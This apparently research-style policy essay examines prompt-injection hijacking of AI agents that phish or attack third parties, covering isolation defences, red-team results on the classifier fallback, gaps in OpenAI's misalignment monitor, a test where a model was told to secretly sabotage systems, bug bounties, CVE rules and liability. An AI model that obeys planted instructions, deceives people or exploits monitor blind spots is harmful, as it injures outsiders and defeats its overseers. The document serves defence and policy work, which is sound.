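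The model applies this policy itself, so a hijacked model might not pause. Software outside the model can enforce the pause more reliably, as long as the agent can't turn it off. Kashyap and colleagues describe a flaw in GitHub Copilot that could let planted text get the agent to stop asking for confirmation before running commands, and then run the attacker's command.

The user may also approve the attack. A project manager who sees a request to send the meeting notes to everyone attending has little reason to hesitate, especially after approving 20 genuine requests that morning. The request may not cause alarm if the email does no damage to the manager's own files or money. Showing the manager the full link and the message that prompted the agent to send it would help.

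### Limiting what a hijack can do

Limited permissions restrict the damage a hijacked agent can do, though they don't detect the hijack. An agent that can draft messages but not send them can't phish anyone unless the user sends the message. Limits that protect only the deployer's files and money do little for outsiders. To protect outsiders, a deployer could also limit whom the agent can write to and how many people it can contact at once, and block links the user didn't supply.

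The limits are hard to set in advance. Kashyap and colleagues criticise some existing defences for requiring someone to list the permitted actions beforehand, which isn't possible for an open-ended task. This is a stronger objection to a detailed list of actions than to a simple limit on the number of recipients, because few people need an assistant that can email 30 colleagues without asking.

Some designs go further and keep outside text away from the model that takes actions. CaMeL, which Wen and colleagues review, sends this text to a second model that has no tools. The main model receives only structured summaries that comply with a set policy. In AgentSys, a similar system by Wen and colleagues, the main agent creates a temporary "worker" for each tool it uses, and the worker can return only values in an expected format.

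In the phishing example, a worker would read each email and might return the sender's name, the subject and a yes or no on whether it needs a reply. The planted instructions would never reach the agent that can send mail.

AgentSys reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 0.78%, and its isolation alone reduced it to 2.19%. Agents using AgentSys completed 64.4% of their ordinary tasks, slightly more than the 63.5% completed by undefended agents. Part of the benefit seems to come from keeping planted text out of the agent's memory, where the model would reread it before every later step. When undefended agents worked on four-step tasks, attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time if the planted text appeared at the first step, 15.4% at the second and 5.9% at the third.

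Isolation mainly stops planted text from choosing the agent's actions. Wen and colleagues distinguish such attacks from those that corrupt the information an agent uses. Suppose the project manager asks the agent to send everyone the link to the notes from a recent email, and the link in that email is the attacker's. The agent would follow the request correctly and still send everyone the malicious link. To prevent this, the system needs a rule about which sources a link can come from. CaMeL can enforce such rules because it tracks the origin of each piece of data, but Kashyap and colleagues point out that existing agents would need substantial rebuilding to use it.

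Results from a defence's own designers call for some caution. Nasr and colleagues found in *The attacker moves second* (2025) that adaptive attackers beat many published defences.

### When one safeguard weakens another

Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 as a coding agent, published in September 2026, provide the clearest evidence that the two kinds of safeguard interact. Gray Swan supplied a strengthened automated attacker that had already practised on the same 40 scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. Fable 5.1's cyber classifier was on, so flagged requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

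Hijacking attempts succeeded 56.9% of the time without the injection probes and 12.8% of the time with them. Without the probes, every success came from the roughly 64% of requests that the cyber classifier passed to Opus 4.8, so the attack must have worked on almost nine in ten of those. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 requests itself and was never hijacked.

The cyber classifier is meant to keep Fable 5.1's hacking ability away from malicious users. In this test, it also switched an innocent user's agent to a model that the attacker could hijack far more often. Testing the model and the classifier separately would not have revealed this problem.

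The results don't show how much of the difference the switch caused. The flagged requests may have contained the most effective attacks anyway. Gray Swan also trained the original version of its attacker against earlier Claude models, and if it did the same with the strengthened version, the attacker may have become especially good at hijacking Opus 4.8. Anthropic's coding results don't include the natural comparison, which would be to run the same attacks on Fable 5.1 with the classifier off.

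Results from other tests are mixed. In the browser test without safeguards against injection, Opus 4.8 took over in 11% of attempts, but those attempts accounted for 20 of the 29 successes. About one in six of them succeeded, compared with fewer than one in 100 where no older model took over. On Gray Swan's benchmark of fixed attacks, the switch made no difference. Attacks succeeded in one of 1,653 runs answered by an older model and four of 5,471 answered by Fable 5.1. The most likely explanation is that the switch is dangerous mainly when an attack happens to suit the older model. The browser results fit this explanation because Anthropic had developed those attacks against Opus 4.8's immediate predecessor.

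The incoming probes also helped some models far more than others. The table shows the strengthened coding attacker's success rate against four models, all with extended thinking on.

| Model | Without probes | With probes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 12.8% | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.9% | 34.1% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 18.2% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 15.8% | 19% |

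Sonnet 5 was the hardest to hijack without probes, but Fable 5.1 was the hardest with them. If the probes had stopped 80% of the successful attacks on Sonnet 5, as they did for Opus 5, the attack success rate for Sonnet 5 would have fallen to 3.9% instead of 15.8%. Many of the attacks that fooled Sonnet 5 were probably also hard for the probes to detect, so nobody can calculate the combined strength of two safeguards from separate tests of each.

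Even with the probes on, the attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic calls the test highly permissive, because real attackers usually can't practise on their exact target or try 200 times unnoticed.

The results don't show that Anthropic should remove the cyber classifier. Opus 4.8 is worse at hacking than Fable 5.1, so switching to it may make a hijack more likely but less dangerous for anyone whose server the agent attacks. Switching doesn't reduce the danger from phishing, because Opus 4.8 can also write a convincing email.

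Anthropic could avoid some of the problem by stopping the task when the classifier flags it. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's programming interface did this for the earlier Fable 5, refusing flagged requests unless the tester had enabled the switch to Opus 4.8. Stopping would annoy users whose work the classifier flags by mistake, but it would prevent the agent from emailing anyone. Falling back to a model that is harder to hijack would be a gentler option. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

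### Would OpenAI's monitor notice a hijack?

OpenAI has a safeguard that could cover hijacked agents, although it wasn't designed for them. OpenAI monitors tool-using Astra traffic for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions the model takes outside the user's instructions. According to OpenAI, the monitor reads the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before acting), its actions, and all of the conversation's inputs and outputs. If the monitor detects something serious, it can automatically pause or end the conversation.

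The monitor covers ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and OpenAI's main programming interface. OpenAI leaves out a second interface, in which Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time. Some requests through the main interface can't be linked to earlier ones. The monitor can flag these requests, but it can't follow the whole task or pause it.

There is good reason to think the monitor would catch many hijacks, because a hijacked agent by definition acts outside the user's instructions. The monitor also has access to both the user's request and the planted text, so it has the information it needs to tell them apart. OpenAI's threat model for cyber harm includes Astra "acting against a live third-party target without explicit trusted-user authorization," which would clearly cover a hijacked agent that attacked a stranger's server.

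It is less clear whether the monitor would catch phishing. OpenAI's examples of what the monitor looks for are unauthorised access to sensitive data, unauthorised transfers of it, and destructive changes. A phishing email to colleagues need not involve any of these. In a separate study of its own employees' coding tasks, OpenAI defined serious misalignment as something a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. If the monitor applies that standard, phishing should count, since most people would strongly object to their agent deceiving colleagues. But the monitor would still have to recognise the email as phishing.

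The reasoning the monitor reads may not help much with that, because a model that has mistaken planted text for the user's words might simply write that the user wants the notes sent out. OpenAI also found that Astra's chain of thought tends to be shorter and less revealing than its predecessor's. The monitor also runs alongside the agent instead of holding each action until it has been checked, so harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. That delay may not matter much in an attack that takes hours, but it matters more for an email, which takes a second to send.

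OpenAI does not appear to have published a test of the monitor on hijacked agents. In the closest test, OpenAI told Astra to secretly sabotage OpenAI's systems while doing a coding task, then removed the secret instructions from the record before the monitors read it. A monitor designed for that test and given the full record caught almost all of the sabotage. OpenAI's regular internal system sometimes gave the sabotage too low a priority to alert the security team immediately.

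A hijack might be easier to spot than this sabotage, because the planted instructions would still be in the record. But OpenAI's monitors checked for damage to its own systems, which is much easier to define than damage to a third party. OpenAI could test this by running the monitor on agents hijacked in a simulated office and reporting how often it raised an alert and whether the alert came before the email was sent.

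Even a late alert could help third parties. Business customers can have OpenAI's alerts sent to their own security teams, who could then warn everyone the agent had written to. A colleague who is warned within ten minutes may not have opened the link the agent sent.

### What third parties can do

People outside the user's organisation have some defences of their own. Websites and mail providers can limit how much traffic they accept from each account. These rate limits would slow an agent that was sending spam or flooding a website, even if nobody knew it had been hijacked.

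Existing safeguards do little against small attacks spread over many accounts. If 1,000 hijacked agents each email 30 people, they send 30,000 messages, but no single account sends an unusual number. Skilled agents may also get around bans and rate limits. The helpful-only Mythos 5.1 scored close to the maximum in Anthropic's simulated influence campaigns despite both. However, it could create and acquire new accounts, while a hijacked assistant may have access only to its user's accounts.

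Recipients would also benefit from knowing when an agent wrote to them. Labels are more useful here than against most abuse, because the deployer of a hijacked agent is honest, while criminals who run their own agents have no reason to label them honestly. The mail software should add the label, because a hijacked model might leave it out. A label wouldn't show that the agent had been hijacked, and people may stop noticing labels once agents write most routine email. But it would give a colleague a reason to check an unexpected link, and the IT department would know to look at the agent's logs as well as the password.

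Websites could also identify agents and require a person's approval before accepting a payment, a review or a change to shared code from one. This would inconvenience legitimate users of agents, so it makes most sense for actions that are hard to undo.

Finally, a third party can report the abuse to the deployer. The deployer of a hijacked agent wants the abuse to stop, whereas a criminal reported to their service provider will often try to continue it. The deployer can turn off the agent, find the planted text in its logs and warn the other recipients. It can also send the text to the model's developer, who may be able to search for it in other customers' traffic, as far as privacy commitments allow.

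This only works if the recipient knows whom to contact and the deployer logs what the agent reads as well as what it sends. Phoning the project manager to report the problem would be better than emailing, because the hijacked agent may read the email first.

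## Who should be responsible for the risk?

No single team or company can both see a hijacked agent attacking an outsider and fix the weakness that allowed it. The organisation that runs the agent is best placed to see the attack but usually can't change the model. The model's developer can train the model to resist planted text but often doesn't know whom a particular agent can write to. It would probably work best for each to fix the part it controls, with one named person following each case until someone has warned the victims. Current rules fall short of this. The large AI companies now pay researchers to report many kinds of hijack, but they mostly judge a hijack by its effect on the product's own users.

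### Five candidates

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should generally bear its cost. With a hijacked agent, who that is depends on who can see the attack and who can fix its cause. It also matters whether a team loses anything by doing nothing, and whether a victim would think to contact that team.

| Candidate | Can it see the attack? | Can it fix the cause? | Does it bear the cost? | Will the victim contact it? |
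|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's misuse team | Sometimes, if the agent's action looks harmful | No, but it can block some harmful actions | Very little | Very unlikely |
| Developer's security or robustness team | Mostly in tests and researchers' reports | Partly, by training the model | A little, through reputation | Unlikely |
| Product team that builds the agent | Often, if it records what the agent reads and does | Partly, through permissions, approvals and isolation | Some, if customers leave | Possibly |
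| Deployer | Yes, if it keeps logs | Partly, by restricting the agent or turning it off | Some, through reputation and lawsuits | Very likely |
| Outside body | Only after somebody reports it | No | None | Only if people know it takes reports |

The misuse team is less suited to be responsible for this risk than it may seem. Its staff probably know more about phishing and fraud than anyone else at the company, but many of their measures restrict the account holder, who is innocent when an agent is hijacked. If they block one email the agent tries to send, the planted message is still in the inbox, and the agent may read it again the next day.

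The security team comes closest to being responsible for the cause of these attacks, though the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, doubts that anyone can fix it. Its researchers Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf showed that agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI could run an attacker's program while checking someone else's code for security problems. They argue that developers can't fix the flaw in the model and that deployers will struggle to compensate for it. They advise against using any agent that reads untrusted text if it can also run arbitrary code or reach critical systems.

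If they are right, only the deployer can eliminate the risk, by deciding not to use the agent. But developers can reduce it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. A developer that can do this should be responsible for doing it, even if some attacks still succeed.

The product team may work for the model's developer, as with Claude Code, or for another company that rents the model, as at Cline. It decides which tools the agent has, when the agent must ask for approval, and how many people it can email at once. These decisions probably protect outsiders more than anything else except preventing the hijack. But restrictions also make the product slower and more annoying to use, so the team has a commercial reason to keep them light.

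The victim will call the deployer, because the phishing email came from the deployer's address. The deployer can also turn the agent off within minutes. But its ordinary security precautions may not work against a hijacked agent. Li and colleagues point out that desktop security assumes most users mean well, that the prospect of being caught deters many of the rest, and that people act fairly slowly. A hijacked agent acts much faster than a person, and deterring the person whose account it uses doesn't help, because that person isn't the attacker. A small firm may also have nobody who can read an agent's logs.

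Whoever takes the lead on this risk, the colleagues whose passwords are stolen suffer most of the harm. Each party that could take the lead therefore has less reason to act than it would if its own accounts were at stake.

### What the bug bounties accept

In a bug bounty, a company pays outside researchers to report flaws in its products. The program's rules show which problems the company has agreed to treat as its own.

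OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty in March for problems that don't meet the usual criteria for a security vulnerability. It accepts cases in which an attacker's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak the user's data or perform "a harmful action". The wording doesn't specify who must be harmed, so phishing the user's colleagues should qualify. The bounty excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI covers only in occasional private programmes on particular harms.

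The attack must work at least half the time. This threshold makes a report easier to verify, but it is a poor measure of danger to outsiders. An attack that works 10% of the time, planted where 1,000 similar agents will read it, would hijack about 100 of them. The threshold may exclude fewer effective attacks than it seems to, since many successful attacks from the Gray Swan competition worked at least half the time when Dziemian and colleagues repeated them.

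Google reorganised its rewards in October 2025 after admitting that "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear", TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports. The top category covers attacks that change the victim's account or data with a clear effect on security. SecurityWeek reports a base reward of up to $20,000 for these attacks in Google's flagship products. According to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, qualifying attacks include planted text that makes Google Home unlock a door or causes a summary of someone's email to be sent to the attacker. An agent that sends phishing emails from a victim's account might well qualify too, but in Google's examples the person harmed is the user rather than a third party.

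Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* help to explain why responsibility for prompt injection is hard to assign. A March 2025 version distinguishes a security vulnerability, which requires a fix, from an "abuse risk", which is often inherent in a useful feature and requires protections against exploitation at scale. Agent hijacking resembles both. The attacker gains access they shouldn't have, as with a vulnerability, but the cause is the agent's ability to act on what it reads, which its maker can't simply remove. The rules define an abuse risk as unexpected damage "to a user or platform", which leaves out third parties.

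Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* pays between $250 and $30,000 and excludes prompt injections that have no security impact on anyone but the attacker. This sensibly rules out reports from people who have only tricked their own chatbot. However, the rule requires an impact on other "users", which may not cover a colleague who receives a phishing email but doesn't use Copilot.

The phishing report should still qualify, because Microsoft rates an injection as critical if it lets an attacker take privileged actions on another user's behalf without that user doing anything. Sending mail from the project manager's account fits that description. The rating would be the same for one email as for 3,000, because it depends on the misuse of the project manager's authority, not the number of recipients.

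Microsoft also limits which agents it takes responsibility for. Its rules for a hacking event in early 2026 excluded agents that customers had designed insecurely, as well as flaws that Microsoft could address by changing only the documentation. In its regular Copilot programme, Microsoft tells researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's model to OpenAI.

Anthropic's rules are the hardest to apply to a hijack. Its policy, published in May 2026, covers its infrastructure and code, and directs problems with the model's "content and responses" to a separate mailbox. A hijacked agent involves both, since the model produces the wrong response and the product carries it out. Anthropic accepts reports of ways to bypass Claude Code's permission prompt for running commands, but warns that it may close many as duplicates while it works on a broader fix. The policy also excludes "social engineering (including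 phishing attempts)". This is presumably aimed at researchers who trick people to gain access, but someone sorting reports quickly could apply it to an agent that sends phishing emails.

### When a vendor calls it expected behaviour

A company can also accept that a report is accurate but decline to treat the behaviour as a flaw. When a user lets Claude Code edit files without asking, other software on the machine may run the edited files. Anthropic's policy makes this the responsibility of the user who turned the setting on. That is reasonable for risks to the user's own computer, but less so if the edited file goes into a shared project, because the people who download it did not choose the setting.

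Security researcher Aonan Guan had more mixed results when reporting flaws in three coding agents. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes how Guan used text in GitHub projects to hijack the agents and steal the keys and tokens they held. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, at first dismissed the report as a "known issue" that it couldn't reproduce, then paid $500. Google paid an undisclosed amount. Anthropic raised its severity score for the flaw from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10, paid $100 and added a warning to its documentation. Anthropic's current policy sets $100 as the standard reward for a report that leads only to a documentation change.

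None of the three companies published a security advisory. That matters for outsiders because an attacker can use a token stolen from an agent to send software to thousands of developers, as happened with Cline.

Companies sometimes change their minds. Rehberger showed that planted text could make Claude upload private files to an attacker's account, and the files were again the user's own. Anthropic then began to treat such flaws as reportable, according to TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers*.

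### How a hijack gets a CVE number

Software flaws normally get a public identifier called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which lets companies check whether they are running an affected version. Guan argues that without one, vulnerability scanners won't flag the problem and users of older versions may never hear of it. The security company Zafran also thinks AI problems take longer to fix after discovery because they lack such identifiers.

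The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, forbid refusing a CVE number just because a product uses AI. They define a vulnerability as a product weakness that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. The organisation with the most suitable remit, usually the product's supplier, gets the first chance to assign a number. If a flaw is already public and the supplier declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation must decide whether it is a vulnerability and, if so, have someone else assign the number. The rules favour assigning a number in doubtful cases.

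This is an unusually strong procedure, because it lets an outside body overrule a company's view of its own product. But several rules make it harder to apply to hijacked agents:

- Getting past a detector that everyone knows to be imperfect doesn't normally count, so an attack that merely evades an injection probe probably wouldn't qualify.
- Insecure default settings should count, but the organisation assigning numbers may disregard defaults that are well documented and widely known. A supplier that responds to a report by adding a warning to its documentation may therefore weaken the case for a number.
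- A risky setting that an authorised user turned on shouldn't count if its effects are well documented.
- Products that were never publicly available shouldn't get numbers, which rules out an agent that a company built for its own staff.

People also disagree about whether the flaw belongs to the model or to the product built on it. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* compares the model to a database that works as designed while a badly written application exposes it to attackers. NVIDIA adds that users would learn from a model's CVE number only that it shares the weaknesses of all models, which gives them nothing to fix. It makes a possible exception for a model that someone has deliberately corrupted during training. The CVE Board's AI working group, which was drafting guidance on prompt injection, similarly told the board that most problems arise in applications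 rather than in models (CVE Board, 2025).

NVIDIA is right that a number should identify something people can repair. But the database comparison doesn't fully hold because, as David C points out, prompt injection has no complete fix. NVIDIA also releases models, so it has an interest in what the numbers are assigned to.

The CVE rules have a test for products that depend on other products. If the underlying product can be used securely, each application that uses it insecurely gets its own number. If it cannot, a single number covers the shared problem. On a strict reading of the AI Now Institute's argument, that single number would go to the model, at least for agents that combine untrusted text with wide powers. But designs that keep outside text away from the part of the agent that acts suggest that a model can be used reasonably securely. When the organisation assigning numbers is uncertain,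 the rules recommend a separate number for each application. This is probably the most useful outcome here, since each deployer could then look up its own product.

Some prompt injection flaws do get CVE numbers. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a public listing, had 29 CVE records under the official category for prompt injection in November 2026. The newest concerned users who could get a chat assistant to reveal its hidden instructions, which Microsoft's bounty rules would normally exclude. A record in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* is more relevant to hijacking. It covers an Amazon toolkit for building agents, in which a crafted prompt could bypass the request for human approval and run code. A CVE number works well for a flaw like that, because Amazon fixed it in a new version that deployers can install. It is less useful when the only remedy is a model that obeys planted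 text somewhat less often.

### What the law requires

Criminal liability falls mostly on the attacker. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 and the EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems all depend heavily on what the accused intended or knew. Someone who plants a phishing instruction intends the result, even though another person's agent carries it out. The agent's user, a project manager who only wanted a summary of the morning's mail, does not. UK law also covers some reckless damage to computers, but only if the accused knew the act was unauthorised.

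A claim for negligence doesn't require intent. In England and in the United States, where negligence is mostly state law, a colleague who lost money would generally have to show that the deployer owed them a duty of care, breached it and caused the loss. The deployer could blame the attacker, but that defence is weaker when the crime was foreseeable, and researchers have been warning about indirect prompt injection since early 2023. A bigger obstacle may be that courts in both countries are often reluctant to compensate strangers for purely financial losses, which are what phishing usually causes. A deployer that ignored a colleague's warning and left the agent running would be much easier to sue than one that didn't know about the attack.

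Since January 2026, California has also barred people who develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute that they were responsible.

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" must assess at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also track and report serious incidents. A hijacked agent could contribute to a large cyberattack, so a developer could reasonably include hijacking in its assessment. But a phishing email to 30 colleagues is much smaller than the attacks the code is meant to address.

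The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software products more generally, though it leaves out many services that run purely online. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in a product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. They must also inform affected users. Most of the other duties begin in December 2027, including one to minimise the harm a product does to the availability of other people's devices and networks. That duty would naturally cover a hijacked agent that floods a website with traffic, and it is the clearest published rule about harm to outsiders. It doesn't cover phishing, because phishing leaves the recipient's systems running normally, and the duty to inform users doesn't extend to the people on their calendars.

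California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, a threshold that almost no realistic hijack would reach.

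California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, may be a better guide to responsibility to outsiders. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the break-in at Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. No attacker had hijacked the OpenAI agents involved. If a court accepts that a developer must guard against foreseeable harm to strangers, victims of hijacked agents could use the same argument. But OpenAI developed, deployed and used those agents itself, so it had nobody to share the blame with. In the phishing example, those roles could belong to two or three companies and an innocent employee, and each company could blame the others.

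### Standards bodies and government testers

CAISI is the most obvious outside body in the United States. In February 2026 it launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led standards, open protocols for connecting agents, and research on agents' security and identity. The work on identity could help victims of a hijack if it showed whose agent had sent a message. CAISI had earlier run hijacking tests and analyzed the Gray Swan competition.

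The questions NIST published for CAISI in January also touch on the boundary between companies. One is what documentation model developers should give to the companies that build agents with their models, and whether some disclosures could create new vulnerabilities. Another is how to detect security incidents after deployment. Good answers to both would make it easier to pass reports of a hijack from one company to the next. But CAISI's standards are voluntary, and it doesn't handle complaints from people who receive phishing emails.

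The UK AI Security Institute tests models and helped to develop several of the hijacking tests. It reported on 1 December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The safeguards were off, there were no active defenders, and a setup error had given the models extra access. The result suggests how much damage a capable agent could do to an outsider once it obeyed an attacker, but not how easily an attacker could make it obey.

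An outside body could help most by spotting the same planted text at several companies. In *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Mahmood (2026) argues that fear of breaking competition law discourages US developers from working together on security. Mahmood wants the government to confirm in guidance that they may share information about threats. Sharing would be especially useful against hijacking, because some attacks in the Gray Swan competition worked on models from several companies. A developer that blocked a planted message without telling anyone would protect only its own customers' contacts.

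### From the first complaint to the fix

Suppose the project manager's agent has emailed 30 people, and one of them notices that the link to the meeting notes leads to a strange login page. That person's report has to go through several people before anyone fixes the cause.

The colleague first has to report the email to the project manager or the IT department, because nobody will investigate if they simply delete it. If IT treats the incident as a stolen password, both the agent and the planted message stay in place. IT staff need to know that the account has an agent attached, and they need a record of what the agent read.

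IT then has to contact whoever made the agent. Bug bounties are a poor route for this because companies designed them for researchers. Anthropic requires a working demonstration with steps to reproduce it, and Microsoft asks for the conversation's identifier, which someone has to retrieve from the project manager's session. OpenAI's safety programme requires evidence that the attack works half the time, but an IT department has only one incident. To get that evidence, it would have to send the planted message repeatedly to a test agent, which most offices have no reason to own. If IT's own company built the agent, there may be no outside product team to contact.

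When the agent's maker uses another company's model, it may have to pass the report on again. Microsoft wants weaknesses in OpenAI's models reported to OpenAI, and a researcher who finds a hijack in Copilot could reasonably see it as one of those. But OpenAI's safety bounty is for risks in OpenAI's own products, so each company could conclude in good faith that the report belonged with the other.

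The report still has to reach the right people within the model's developer. OpenAI at least acknowledges this problem by saying it may move reports between its safety and security programmes "depending on scope and ownership". Anthropic takes reports through a form for security flaws, its bounty programmes, an address for users' safety concerns and the mailbox for model problems. A case involving an innocent user, a model's mistake and a phishing email could plausibly go to any of the four. If the company treats it as ordinary phishing, it may investigate the project manager's account and never look at the planted message.

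Once the developer or the product team has a fix, it has to tell everyone else who runs the agent. Training a better model helps customers who switch to it, but those who stay on an older version may not know they need to switch. The companies paid for Guan's three reports but published no advisory.

That makes five hand-offs: from the colleague to IT, from IT to the agent's maker, from the maker to the model's developer, to the right team inside the developer, and from there to other customers. If each hand-off worked 80% of the time, only about 33% of cases (0.8⁵) would get through all five. Even at 95% each, nearly a quarter would be lost. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why a chain of fairly competent teams can still lose many cases.

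No one has clearly taken on the job of warning the other 29 colleagues. The deployer is best placed to do it because it has the list of recipients. It should warn them as soon as IT confirms the attack, without waiting for the model's developer to respond.

### One owner, a named lead or responsibility by layer

The simplest arrangement is to make one team responsible for the whole risk, most naturally the security team at the company that makes the agent. A single owner can't pass the report to another team. It can also catch conflicts between safeguards, such as when the cyber classifier appeared to make Claude Fable 5.1's traffic easier to hijack, because the same people would be responsible for both results. But that team can't choose a customer's permissions, read logs that the customer keeps, or retrain a model that it rents. A team responsible for things it can't change will tend to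 promise less or add more warnings to the documentation.

Shared ownership with a named lead avoids some of this. The misuse, security and product teams each keep their own work, while one person decides who handles a report and checks that somebody has. Google has taken a step in this direction. According to SecurityWeek, a single panel now reviews all rewards and pays the highest amount available under either the abuse rules or the security rules, so researchers don't lose money by filing under the wrong category. The main weakness of this arrangement is that a lead who can't delay a product launch or order a change to the product's permissions can do little more than receive reports and pass them on. Appointing one lead is also difficult across companies that compete or have different lawyers.

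Under responsibility by layer, the model's developer answers for how well the model resists planted text, the product team for tools and approvals, and the deployer for permissions and logs. NVIDIA's argument about CVE numbers and Mahmood's proposal for separate standards for developing models and deploying agents are both in line with this division. This approach makes each party responsible for what it can fix. It also fits the contracts that companies already have with each other, but the colleagues on the calendar have no contract with any of them. All three parties can also do a respectable job and still leave the attack possible. The developer can show that its model resists almost all planted text, the product team can show that it offers an approval setting, and the deployer can show that it followed the instructions.

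It is probably best to assign repairs by layer and to name a lead so that reports don't get lost between companies. The CVE rules suggest how to combine the two. The first company to hear about a hijack would keep the case until another accepted it, and would take it to an outside body if the other company hadn't answered within 72 hours. Three days is far too long to leave a malicious link in 30 inboxes, so the deployer would have to turn off the agent and warn the recipients at once, whatever the companies later decided about the fix.

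Within an AI developer, the security team should probably lead. Its staff already assume that the user is innocent and that an attacker has planted text, whereas misuse specialists would have to drop their usual assumption that the user is to blame. The security team would still need the misuse team's knowledge of fraud to recognise a phishing email that targets someone other than the user.
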